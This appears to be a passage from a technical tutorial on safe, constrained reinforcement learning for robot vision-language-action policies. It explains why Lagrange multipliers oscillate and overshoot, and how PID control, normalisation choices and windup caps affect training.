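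Many newer VLAs use flow matching instead. The action starts as random noise $x_0$, and the network moves it in several small steps along a learned velocity field $v_\theta$ until it becomes a motor command $a$. The probability density of the result is

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, o)\,d\tau$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the starting noise and the integral measures how much the flow spreads out or compresses nearby points on the way. Calculating it exactly for an action of 56 numbers can take 56 extra derivative computations at every small step, and PPO then has to differentiate the result.

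A common workaround adds a little random noise at each of the $N$ small steps:

$$x_{n+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(x_n + \tfrac{1}{N}\,v_\theta(x_n, n, o),\ \sigma^2 I\Big)$$

Each step now has a simple Gaussian density, and the log-probability of the whole path is the sum of the $N$ steps' log-densities. The program stores both the path and the final action, and PPO computes its ratio from the path. Standard diffusion models already add noise at each step, so the same calculation applies to them directly. Developers also run PPO on flow-based VLAs. For example, AlphaNeural's page for *SA-VLA*, a 2026 method, lists a PPO training command for the flow-matching model π0.5.

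During training, the multiplier responds to the robot's cost with noise added to its movements. If developers switch the noise off for deployment, the cost may fall, or it may rise if the noise had been helping the robot get out of corners. Whether the deployed robot stays within budget therefore depends on its cost under the sampler used in deployment.

Some methods compute part of the update without using the action's probability. Tayal and Nambi train a safety network that scores an observation and an action together. In dangerous situations, they compute how the score changes with the policy's average action and adjust the policy in the direction that improves the score. This step needs no probability ratio, although their reward term still uses PPO.

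### Action chunks

Large VLAs often output a chunk of several movement steps at once, which saves computation. In *SafeDojo*, each chunk holds 8 steps of 7 numbers, or 56 numbers per decision. In each step, six numbers are for the movement of the gripper's position and orientation, and one is for opening or closing it.

Chunks make the clip range much tighter for each token. If each number has its own token and the probability of all 56 tokens rises by 1%, the ratio for the whole chunk is $1.01^{56} \approx 1.75$, far outside a clip range of 0.1. To keep the ratio below 1.1, the average rise per token would have to be under 0.2%. Developers can loosen this limit by widening the range or by clipping each token's ratio separately. A loss with the flaw described above is also likely to do more damage with chunks, because more samples fall outside the range.

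The robot commits to all eight steps of a chunk before it sees the result of the first, so a collision in the third step counts against the whole chunk. If the program records a cost of 1 for any chunk that contains a violation, eight violating steps count as one. The policy could then meet the cost budget in training but exceed it eightfold in an evaluation that counts every step. Adding up the costs of the steps in each chunk avoids this, and *SafeDojo*'s safety network supports it by predicting a contact probability for each of the eight steps.

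The discount also changes, from 0.99 per step to about 0.92 per chunk. Keeping it at 0.99 per chunk would lengthen the planning horizon from roughly 100 steps to roughly 800. That would help the policy link a choice of doorway to a much later collision, but it would make both value networks' predictions harder to learn.

### Low-rank adapters and value networks

Fine-tuning every parameter of a seven-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory. Adam keeps two running averages per parameter, which take up 56 GB at four bytes each, not counting the weights or gradients. A high-end training GPU has around 80 GB.

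Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce this. Training freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 32, $B$ is 4,096 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 4,096, so together they have about 262,000 entries, or 1.6% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the first rollouts use the pretrained policy unchanged. After each iteration, the machines that run the simulated robots need only the updated adapters. Switching the adapters off recovers the pretrained policy without a second copy in memory, which is useful for a KL anchor.

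LoRA does not keep the robot's behavior close to where it started, since training 1.6% of the parameters can change every action. The low rank may also limit what the robot can learn. Developers have to test whether a rank that is adequate for improving a grasp is also adequate for learning a new behavior, such as giving fragile objects more room. If the cost stays above the budget with adapters but drops below it when the same run trains all the weights, the rank may be too low.

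Using two more full copies of the model as value networks, one for reward and one for cost, would triple the memory for weights. The alternative that uses the least memory adds two small output layers to the policy network. The value losses then change the layers that choose the actions, unless the program blocks those gradients. If it does, the value outputs have to rely on features learned by imitating demonstrations, which may not record how close the arm is to a glass that the demonstrator never touched.

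Tayal and Nambi use a separate safety network instead. Its image encoder starts as a copy of the VLA's encoder where one is available, and they either freeze the copy or keep training it, depending on the environment. A small network on top combines the image features with the action. They train the safety network from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so that it can learn repeatedly from unsafe moments that new rollouts seldom contain. PPO's value networks normally learn only from the latest rollouts, so they cannot use this method without changes.

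A newly added value network also needs a warm-up. If $V_C$ initially predicts zero everywhere, every cost surprise is zero or positive, so no action looks safer than expected. This offset cancels on average over many samples, but within one batch it adds noise that can erode pretrained skills. The usual remedy is to hold the policy fixed for some iterations while both value networks learn from its rollouts. If the multiplier starts near zero, errors in the cost value network have little effect on the policy at first, but errors in the reward value network have almost full weight.

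After an initial warm-up, Tayal and Nambi keep training their safety network alongside the policy so that its scores stay accurate for the situations the changing policy reaches.

### Slow rollouts

A large model also collects experience slowly. At five steps per second, the 15 million steps that Zhang and colleagues used would take one robot about 35 days of continuous operation, or 32 simulated robots about 26 hours if every copy kept up that pace. Chunks reduce the number of times the network has to run. On physical robots, the policy's early violations are a bigger problem than slow collection, because they would happen on real furniture, near real people.

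*SafeDojo* replaces the simulator with its learned video model during policy training. For each group of four tasks, it fine-tunes the video model and the safety network on 1,500 recorded simulator attempts, half with collisions and half without. Policy training then requires no new unsafe attempts. *SafeDojo* adapts the system to a physical robot with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so the system learns what collisions look like only from simulation.

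Generated rollouts drift because the video model predicts each chunk from its own previous output, so errors accumulate over a long attempt. *SafeDojo* tries to make the video model more tolerant of these errors by occasionally freezing the input frames during its training. Drift is a particular concern for cost, because a small error in the gripper's position can change whether it touches an obstacle.

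### Group-relative methods

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers developed for language models, removes the value networks. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting point with the same instruction, and the program scores each attempt $i$ against the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

An attempt that scores above the group average gets a positive advantage, which PPO's clipped update uses in the usual way. Comparing attempts with the group average saves memory and avoids the warm-up.

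Adding a cost constraint raises the question of when to normalize. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare two orders. The program can first merge reward and cost into $S_i = R_i - \lambda C_i$ and then normalize $S$, or it can normalize reward and cost separately within the group and then merge the results:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} - \lambda\,\frac{C_i - \text{mean}(C)}{\text{std}(C)}$$

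Girgis and colleagues argue for normalizing the terms separately before combining them. Combining first means dividing by the spread of the mixture, which depends on $\lambda$, so changing the multiplier on one cost also rescales every other term.

Suppose the attempts in a cluttered kitchen have a standard deviation of 0.5 in reward and 3 in cost, and the two vary independently. At $\lambda = 1$ the mixture's standard deviation is about 3.04, so after normalization each unit of cost lowers the advantage by 0.33. Doubling $\lambda$ raises the standard deviation to 6.02, so each unit of cost still lowers the advantage by 0.33, while each unit of reward counts half as much. If reward and cost are normalized separately, doubling $\lambda$ doubles the penalty on cost.

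Girgis and colleagues also scale the weights of the reward and all costs to add up to one. With a single cost, this is the same as dividing by $1+\lambda$.

Separate normalization does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Merging first keeps the weight of cost relative to reward at $\lambda$ within every group, because both are divided by the same number. Normalizing first changes that weight to $\lambda$ times the ratio of reward's standard deviation to cost's. At $\lambda = 1$, one unit of cost then offsets about 0.17 units of reward in the kitchen above, but 5 units in an empty hallway, where cost has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

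The constrained problem requires the same weight on cost relative to reward everywhere, because a unit of cost uses the same amount of budget wherever it occurs. With separate normalization, training will still bring average cost down to the budget if the multiplier settles, because the multiplier responds to raw cost. But the robot may use that budget badly, taking great care over tiny risks in the hallway and less over large ones in the kitchen. FSRL also normalizes reward and cost advantages separately by default, but over a whole batch of mixed situations, so the relative weight is the same throughout a batch.

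Rare violations show the same effect. If one attempt in a group of 16 breaks a rule and the cost is 0 or 1, the normalized cost of that attempt is about 3.9. If eight of the 16 break it, each of those eight has a normalized cost of 1. If all 16 break it, the spread is zero and the group provides no cost signal, however high the multiplier is, because no attempt was safer than the others. A policy that knocks over the same vase in every attempt cannot learn from that group to avoid it, so developers need enough randomness in the attempts for at least a few to miss the vase.

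Girgis and colleagues tested whether to normalize reward and costs before or after combining them. They used a driving benchmark, mathematical reasoning, and a 10-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal. A fifth of the grid's tiles are lava, the agent's battery runs down as it moves, and each kind of violation is limited to 1%. The team reports that normalizing first kept to the limits more consistently while matching or improving task performance. None of these tests involved a robot arm or household robot, although *SafeDojo* has since used separate normalization to train a VLA, with groups of 16.

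GRPO needs many attempts from an identical starting point. A simulator or video model can provide these easily, but on a physical robot somebody would have to put every object back between attempts. GRPO also gives each attempt a single score, which may be acceptable for a short tabletop task. In a household search lasting hundreds of steps, however, one bump at the end lowers the probability of every careful move before it, and the algorithm has to average over many attempts to identify which move caused the bump. A cost value network can identify the responsible move more precisely if it has learned to predict the bump.

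## Why the multiplier oscillates and cost overshoots

With any policy update, the multiplier λ changes only after the program has measured the current policy's cost. This delay can make cost oscillate around the budget. A cost overshoot is a period of training in which cost stays above the budget before the multiplier corrects it.

### A running total of past excess

As long as λ stays above zero, repeating the dual update $k$ times gives

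$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \alpha \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\big(J_C(\theta_i) - b\big)$$

The multiplier is therefore a running total of past cost excesses, scaled by α. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues traced the oscillations to it.

λ is a running total, so it takes time to build up. If λ starts at 0, the right value is 1, and $\alpha = 0.035$, the amounts by which cost exceeds the budget have to add up to at least $1/0.035 \approx 29$ before λ gets there, for example by cost staying 2.9 over budget for ten updates. A better policy optimizer can spread this excess differently over time but cannot remove it. λ also takes time to come down. It stops rising when cost returns to the budget, but it falls only while cost is below the budget.

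*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a cycle in which the penalty is too weak, then far too strong, so the policy alternates between violating constraints and being overly cautious. The paper calls this instability a broadly recognized problem even for methods with a single multiplier. It studies networks that assign a separate multiplier to every state, where an overshoot in one state also spreads to neighboring states.

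### The oscillator

A simple model shows the size and timing of the swings. Let $u = J_C - b$ be the cost excess and $v = \lambda - \lambda^*$ the multiplier's distance from its final value $\lambda^*$. Assume that training lowers cost at a speed proportional to $v$, with a constant $\kappa$ for how strongly the policy responds. Measuring time in updates,

$$u' = -\kappa v, \qquad v' = \alpha u$$

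Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$u'' = -\kappa\alpha\, u$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. Cost swings around the budget forever, with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{\kappa\alpha}$ updates.

For an illustration, take $\alpha = 0.035$, the rate listed for SafeVLA, with invented values $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\lambda^* = 1$. The period is about 47 updates. If the policy starts exactly on budget with $\lambda = 0$, the solution is

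$$u(t) = \sqrt{\kappa/\alpha}\,\sin\!\big(\sqrt{\kappa\alpha}\,t\big), \qquad \lambda(t) = 1 - \cos\!\big(\sqrt{\kappa\alpha}\,t\big)$$

and the overshoot peaks at $\sqrt{0.5/0.035} \approx 3.8$ cost units.

| Update | Cost minus budget | λ | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Cost has no price, so it starts to rise |
| 12 | +3.8 | 1 | λ reaches its final value just as cost peaks |
| 24 | 0 | 2 | Cost is back on budget, with λ twice as high as it should be |
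| 36 | −3.8 | 1 | The robot is overcautious and λ is still falling |
| 47 | 0 | 0 | The cycle starts again |

The multiplier lags cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues found this 90-degree shift in a training run with a simulated four-legged robot, and describe it as characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers.

Cost cannot be negative, so it can follow the bottom half of the wave only if the budget is at least 3.8. With SafeVLA's search budget of 2.32, cost would fall to zero and stay there while λ slowly decreased.

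The wave's height is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so a smaller multiplier rate makes the overshoot both larger and slower. In the same example:

| α | Peak excess | Period in updates | Excess summed over the first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | 12.0 | 150 | 571 |
| 0.035 | 3.8 | 47 | 57 |
| 0.35 | 1.2 | 15 | 6 |

The convergence proofs still call for a slow multiplier, but they concern only where training ends up.

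### Damping

Real training usually has some friction. Stooke and colleagues set out an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988, which follows the policy parameters $\mathbf{x}$ under continuous updates:

$$\ddot{\mathbf{x}} + A\dot{\mathbf{x}} + \alpha\, g(\mathbf{x})\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

Here $f$ is the negative of the return and $g$ is the cost excess. The matrix $A$ comes from the curvature of return and cost, and it acts as friction. If $A$ is positive definite, it slows movement in every direction and the system converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way. In the spring model, return and cost are linear, so $A$ is zero.

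Adding a friction term to the cup example, $u' = -\kappa v - 0.1u$, lowers the first peak from 3.8 to 2.3, and the next peak is less than a tenth as high as the first. Friction arises when each extra unit of cost gains less return than the one before. The original example has none, because mixing the two routes trades return for cost at a constant rate of 10. A large neural network may or may not have friction, and the swings grow where the curvature is negative. A KL anchor can add friction by pulling the policy back toward the pretrained model.

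### Swings in experiments

Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals among hazards. In most of their test environments, the cost oscillated, or overshot and was slow to settle. On one task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, they tried a wide range of multiplier learning rates. As the rate rose, the oscillations became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, as the model predicts.

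The highest rates also reduced the return, an effect the spring model doesn't capture. On another task, Stooke and colleagues compared rates of 0.001 and 0.1 and plotted cost's share of the policy update, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At 0.1, this share jumped between its extremes, so some updates taught the policy almost nothing about the task. A high rate therefore removes the slow waves by making λ react to every fluctuation.

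These robots started from random networks, whereas the benchmark *RedRFT* (2025) fine-tunes a pretrained language model to write prompts that provoke toxic replies, with a limit on how much gibberish the prompts contain. Under the plain multiplier update, a badly chosen rate made λ oscillate severely and destabilized fine-tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that turning PPO into a constrained method takes only a small code change, which hides this problem.

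### Causes in pretrained robot policies

A pretrained policy often starts far over budget while λ starts near zero. SafeVLA's search run began with a cost of 13.5 against a budget of 2.32 and λ at 0.001. With the illustrative $\kappa$ of 0.5, cost reaches the budget after about 14 updates, when λ is about 4.1, four times its final value. λ can then fall by at most $0.035 \times 2.32 \approx 0.08$ per update, even if the robot breaks no rules, so returning to 1 takes at least 38 updates. Tight budgets make this asymmetry worse because cost can be far above a small budget but never far below it.

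*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the same problem in general terms. It reports that when the multiplier is used to close a large initial gap at once, cost spikes early in training and λ swings, even if the policy could eventually meet the limit.

Starting $\lambda$ higher shortens the first overshoot. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, notes that a low initial multiplier delays the search for safe policies. But a high one risks teaching a competent robot to do nothing before it has learned a safe way to do the task. Guessing $\lambda^*$ correctly does not solve the problem either, because each round improves the policy only partly and, as Stooke and colleagues point out, $\lambda$ may drift away even if it starts at $\lambda^*$. The right value also moves during training. On SafeVLA's fetch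 task, reward-only training tripled the pretrained robot's cost, so a constrained run has to counter a tendency toward higher cost that grows as the robot becomes more capable.

Low policy learning rates add to the overshoot when the robot starts over budget. SafeVLA uses a policy learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, while the driving agents in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* use small networks and a rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, 15 times higher, with the same multiplier rate of 0.035. Their standard setup also allows up to about 3,100 gradient steps between multiplier updates, whereas SafeVLA makes four passes over 4,096 stored steps. The networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a multiplier rate that suits a quickly changing policy may be too high for one that changes slowly.

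If $\kappa$ in the search example is 0.05 instead of 0.5, cost takes about 40 updates to reach the budget, and λ peaks at 10.4. Because the update divides by $1+\lambda$, raising λ from 4.1 to 10.4 increases cost's share of the update only from 80% to 91%, but λ then has much further to fall.

Delay also amplifies the oscillation. In the spring model, if the program updates λ before the policy, using the rollouts it has just collected, the oscillation stays the same size. If it updates λ after the policy, the policy trains with a λ that is one round older, and each oscillation is about 50% larger than the last. The OmniSafe code updates λ first, while its tutorial updates the policy first.

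Long episodes add more delay. With 128 steps per robot between updates, a 600-step episode spans almost five updates, so its total cost comes from several successive policies. Averaging over the last 100 episodes would smooth the estimate but cover about 15 updates of data. That data would be about seven updates old on average, a seventh of the period in the example.

The cost estimates are also noisy, because each update uses only about seven full-length episodes. Suppose a policy exactly meets its budget of 2.32 because one episode in ten has a cost of 23.2 and the rest have none. The average cost in a batch of seven episodes then has a 48% chance of being zero, a 37% chance of being 3.3, and a 15% chance of being 6.6 or more.

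The plain update averages these errors over time, but meanwhile they accumulate in λ. If the policy did not respond to λ, the errors would typically move λ by about 0.9 over 100 updates, close to its final value of 1 in the example. Because the policy does respond, the errors keep restarting swings that friction had reduced.

### What a rate of 0.035 means

Developers often copy the multiplier's settings from an earlier project, but the same settings can produce very different training runs, partly because reward scales differ. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct λ ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues found that training then behaved as if they had divided the multiplier's settings by 10. In the spring model, the overshoot grows from 3.8 to 38.

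A less obvious problem is that updating the multiplier with Adam, as SafePO's example code does, makes the first step equal to the learning rate whatever the size of the violation. This happens because Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and on the first update that ratio is always 1 or −1.

*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* documents this for OmniSafe. Two driving runs began with cost excesses of 45.45 and 150.40, yet λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. The table compares this increase with what the plain rule would have produced.

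| Run | First excess | λ after one update, plain ascent | λ after one update, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, first run | 45.45 | 1.6 | 0.036 |
| Driving, second run | 150.40 | 5.3 | 0.036 |
| SafeVLA search task | 11.2 | 0.39 | 0.036 |

Only the driving runs' Adam values are measurements. The others follow from the two rules.

After the first update, the multiplier in the driving experiments changed by less than 0.046 per epoch at this rate, so a run of 50 epochs cannot raise λ above about 2.3. In one group of three simulated racing runs of that length, λ averaged 1.26 at the end while cost averaged 40.2 against a limit of 25, and two of the three runs were over the limit. The multiplier may have risen too slowly to bring cost under the limit in 50 epochs. Another possible explanation is the reward bonus these runs received from an image model, since a similar setup without it had an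 average cost of 20.9 over two runs.

Adam can also make λ slow to come down. Its average of squared gradients normally covers about a thousand updates, so early violations stay in the denominator and shrink later steps. Suppose cost is 11 over budget for 10 updates and then 1 under budget for 90. By the end, the plain rule would lower λ by 0.035 per update, and Adam by only about 0.01. Adam also averages the gradient itself over about ten updates, so λ can keep rising for a while after cost drops below the budget.

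Zhang and colleagues give the plain update rule for λ in SafeVLA, but they may have used Adam. They ran OmniSafe, and their initial value and learning rate match the OmniSafe runs that used Adam. At the search task's starting cost, λ would take about three updates to reach 1 under the plain rule and about 29 under Adam.

### SafeVLA's training curves

Zhang and colleagues plot success rate, average cumulative cost and the multiplier λ during training on SafeVLA's search task. Cost usually falls below the limit within about 1 million steps and stays stable afterward. Success rate rises rapidly over the same period, then more gently. The multiplier climbs quickly at first but takes a long time to settle. Zhang and colleagues attribute this slow convergence to the need to keep balancing safety against task performance.

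These results are more reassuring than the frictionless model because cost overshoots the budget once instead of repeatedly. But 1 million steps is about 244 updates, so the overshoot lasts much longer than the 14 updates in the illustration. The robot must respond to λ more slowly than the example assumes, or λ must rise more slowly, as it would under Adam.

The size of λ could show whether the run used the plain rule or Adam. If cost fell in a straight line from 13.5 to 2.32 over those 244 updates, the plain rule would push λ to about 48, giving cost 98% of the weight in the policy update. A rapid rise in success would then be surprising. Adam could raise λ by at most about 8.5 over the same updates. The estimate of 48 assumes the straight line, and a steeper early fall in cost would make it smaller.

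A slow-settling multiplier may also mean that training had not reached its balance point. For λ to stay constant above zero, average cost must equal the budget. The final policy's evaluated cost was 1.854, about 0.47 below the limit. If training cost was similarly low, the plain update rule would have lowered λ by about 0.016 per update, and a multiplier near 48 would have needed almost 12 million more steps to return to 1. In that case, λ would have penalized cost too heavily for most of the run, and the robot may have lost some task performance unnecessarily.

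The search task is also a mild test of overshoot. Reward-only training barely changed cost there, so the constrained run mostly had to remove high-cost behavior the robot already had. The fetch task would be a harder test because learning to succeed at it raises cost, but the published curves don't cover it.

### Violations during training

The constrained problem restricts the policy that training finally produces. Stooke and colleagues also write down a stricter problem, in which every policy along the way has to meet the limit, and measure how far training falls short of it with the sum

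$$C_{\text{FOM}} = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - b\big)$$

using undiscounted cost. A run can end with a perfectly safe policy and still have a very large sum. Under the plain rule, the sum can never be smaller than $(\lambda^* - \lambda_0)/\alpha$ if λ ends at $\lambda^*$, because λ only rises when cost is over budget.

For a robot that trains in simulation and then works with a fixed policy, the final policy's cost matters most. Violations in a simulator do no physical damage, and the cost value network needs some of them to learn from. Oscillation still matters because the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops. In the spring example, stopping at update 12 would produce a policy 3.8 units over budget, and stopping at update 36 would produce an overcautious one.

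On a physical robot, or in any system that keeps learning after deployment, violations during training are themselves harmful. If SafeVLA's search run had taken place in real homes with 600-step episodes, its first million steps would have been about 1,700 searches. Under the straight-line assumption, the robot would have broken rules on about 13,000 steps before its average cost met the budget.

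Removing the overshoot would not make that run acceptable. Over the remaining 14 million steps, or about 23,000 searches, a robot that stayed exactly on budget would break rules at another 54,000 steps. Developers training on real hardware would need a much smaller budget, a limit on total violations across the whole run, or a separate safeguard that stops the robot before it makes contact.

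## PID control and other ways to steady the multiplier

The plain dual update sets the multiplier λ from the running total of past cost excesses, so λ responds late. Stooke and colleagues added two faster signals, how far cost is over budget now and how quickly it is rising. The combination of all three is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which engineers have long used to hold a temperature or a speed at a target.

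### The three terms

The PID multiplier is

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big)$$

where $\Delta_k = J_C - b$ is the current cost excess, $I_k$ is its running total and $\partial_k$ is the recent rise in cost. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set how strongly λ responds to each.

The integral term is the plain update, with $K_I$ in place of the step size α. It is the only term that can keep λ above zero when cost is steady and exactly on budget. Without it, training would keep penalizing harm only if the robot stayed over budget.

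The proportional term raises λ as soon as cost exceeds the budget and returns to zero when the excess does. When cost is under budget, the term is negative, so λ falls faster than it would with the integral term alone.

The derivative term raises λ while cost is climbing, even if cost is still within budget. Stooke and colleagues set the term to zero when cost falls, so that an improvement does not immediately weaken the penalty.

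One round of the update, with the smoothing settings from their experiments, runs as follows.

1. Average the undiscounted cost of the episodes that ended in this iteration, and subtract the budget to get $\Delta$.
2. Add $\Delta$ to $I$, and reset $I$ to zero if the result is negative.
3. Smooth the excess by keeping 95% of the old smoothed value and adding 5% of the new measurement.
4. Smooth the cost in the same way with weights of 90% and 10%, and take $\partial$ as its rise over the last 15 iterations, or zero if it fell.
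5. Compute λ from the formula above, using the smoothed excess in the proportional term.
6. Update the policy along the gradient

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_R - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_C, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert}$$

The factor β rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so at λ = 1 the two have equal influence whatever the units of reward and cost. Most of the 2020 experiments left β at 1. In a separate test, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, and the learning curves were nearly identical when β rescaled the cost gradient.

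The scaling needs separate reward and cost gradients, which requires a second backward pass through the large robot policy. When the robot rarely breaks a rule, the cost gradient is mostly noise, and β enlarges that noise to the size of the reward gradient.

### Damping the oscillator

In the spring model of cost and λ, adding a proportional term changes the equation for the cost excess $u$ to

$$u'' + \kappa K_P\,u' + \kappa K_I\,u = 0$$

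The middle term is friction. Critical damping is the smallest amount of friction that brings cost back to budget without swinging past it, and it requires

$$K_P = 2\sqrt{K_I/\kappa} = 2\sqrt{0.035/0.5} \approx 0.53$$

The table uses the same starting point as before, with cost on budget and λ at 0.

| $K_P$ | Highest excess | Furthest below budget | Highest λ | Updates until cost stays within 0.1 of budget |
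|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | Never |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 49 |
| 0.53 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.05 | 65 |

A gain above the critical value lowers the peak further, but cost then takes longer to settle because the integral must still supply all of the final λ, and it grows slowly when the excess is small. In all three damped rows, the excess eventually adds up to about 29 units, which is the final λ of 1 divided by the $K_I$ of 0.035. Proportional control stops the violations from recurring in waves, but reducing this total requires a higher $K_I$ or an integral that starts above zero.

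In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for a broader class of problems. They showed that, for quadratic problems with equality constraints, critical damping may be impossible without a proportional term.

The derivative term slows changes in cost. With $K_D = 2$, cost in the model starts rising at 0.25 units per update instead of 0.5. Stooke and colleagues caution that this term may be prone to instability because it depends on how the cost function curves.

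Real cost measurements are noisy, and the proportional term passes the noise straight into λ. For the robot described earlier, with one very high-cost episode in ten, the average cost over seven episodes has a standard deviation of about 2.6. At $K_P = 0.53$, this noise typically moves λ by 1.4 at each update, compared with 0.09 under the plain rule. In a fair classification experiment by Sohrabi and colleagues, the unsmoothed proportional term amplified noise and made training unstable.

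Smoothing with the 95% weight cuts the 1.4 to about 0.2, but it also delays the signal by about 19 updates. In a model whose swings last 47 updates, that delay removes most of the benefit. The first peak reaches 2.9 instead of 1.4, and each later wave is still about two-thirds as high as the one before. The same delay would matter less at $K_I = 0.001$, a value Stooke and colleagues often used, because the undamped swings would then last about 280 updates.

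### From Safety Gym to later tests

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated arenas with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and they set the gains by hand.

On the four-legged task where they had varied only the integral gain, they added proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. Proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise when $K_I$ was above 0.0001, and return stayed high when $K_I$ was below 0.1. Over that range, it also lowered the summed violations on all four tasks compared, with four runs per point. Above 0.1, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

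In one test of the derivative term, the cost limit rose during training, from 10 to 35 on the simplest task. With the term, cost climbed toward the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. The results surpassed the Safety Gym baselines published at the time.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and a plain one, even after substantial tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to goals, average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without.

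Spoor and colleagues also ran PID on their eight tasks, and neither PID nor the plain rule was consistently better. At a cost limit of 25, a two-legged walker ended with a cost of 22.6 under the plain rule and 29.8 under PID, with nearly the same return. A four-legged robot at the same limit ended at 27.8 under the plain rule and 18.6 under PID. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), concluded that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains instead of solving it.

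That comparison provides little evidence about well-tuned PID control, because it used a single setting, $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ and $K_D = 0$. Spoor and colleagues list this as a limitation. At this $K_P$, an excess of 100 cost units adds only 0.01 to λ through the proportional term. If the policies responded as in the spring model, critical damping would require a $K_P$ of about 0.028, nearly 300 times as large.

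Sohrabi and colleagues tuned the gains, but on problems outside reinforcement learning. In one, a simple classifier had to separate two classes of flowers with a margin, and the correct multipliers were known. Of the methods they tried, including the Adam optimizer, only PI control, which omits the derivative term, converged to the correct values. It needed a proportional gain of at least 1, and a larger proportional gain widened the range of integral gains $K_I$ that worked.

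In another experiment, an image classifier had to keep at most 30% of each layer. Plain dual ascent left the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, which lowered accuracy. PI control kept every layer within 2 points of the limit and raised test accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2%.

Sohrabi and colleagues also explained why momentum makes the oscillation worse. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, and Adam includes a form of it. They proved that the most common version is equivalent to PI control with a negative proportional gain. For example, a momentum of 0.9 and a step size of 0.035 correspond to $K_I = 0.35$ and $K_P = -3.15$, with the error smoothed at a weight of 0.9. The negative gain enlarges the swings because it makes λ rise faster when cost is already falling. Developers who pass the cost excess through Adam, as OmniSafe does, therefore add some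 of the behavior that PID control is meant to remove.

According to *CSPO* (2026), PID control reduces oscillation but adds hyperparameters to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* proposes active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates whatever is pushing cost off target and compensates for it. The paper claims that this avoids retuning for each environment, and it compares training curves for the plain, PID and ADRC rules over five seeds.

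### Integral windup

Integral windup, the slow fall of a multiplier that has climbed too high, is a particular risk for a pretrained robot policy that starts far over budget. In the spring model of SafeVLA's search run, which starts 11.2 over budget, the plain rule pushed λ to 4.1 by the time cost fell to the budget.

With $K_P = 0.53$, λ instead starts at about 5.9 and falls along with the cost. Cost reaches the budget after 11 updates, when λ is 1.4, and then dips only 0.6 below it. But cost has 86% of the weight in the first policy update, before the robot has had a chance to find a safe way to do its task. Starting the smoothed excess at zero makes the proportional term build up gradually.

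The derivative term also needs care because the published algorithm starts the previous cost at zero, so the pretrained robot's entire cost of 13.5 would count as a sudden rise. Developers can avoid this by first measuring the pretrained policy's cost and using it as the starting value.

A cap on λ is the simplest protection, but in a PID multiplier the cap must also apply to the integral term. Suppose the robot stays 1 unit over budget for 1,000 updates with $K_I = 0.035$ and a cap of 15. The integral term reaches 35 while λ stays at 15. If cost then drops to 1 unit under budget, the integral term takes more than 570 updates to fall back to 15, and λ barely moves in the meantime. Under the plain rule, λ is the integral, so one cap is enough.

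*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes windup under a tight constraint and an unsafe starting policy, and replaces the running total with a weighted one:

$$I \leftarrow I + w\,(\Delta - I)$$

The integral now moves a fraction $w$ of the way toward the latest excess, so it can never exceed the largest excess measured. But older excesses fade from it, so when training settles, $I$ equals the current excess, and λ can then stay positive only if cost stays over budget. With $K_P = 0.53$, $K_I = 0.035$ and a final λ of 1, cost would settle about 1.8 above the budget of 2.32. Developers who use this rule need much larger gains or a training budget set below the real one.

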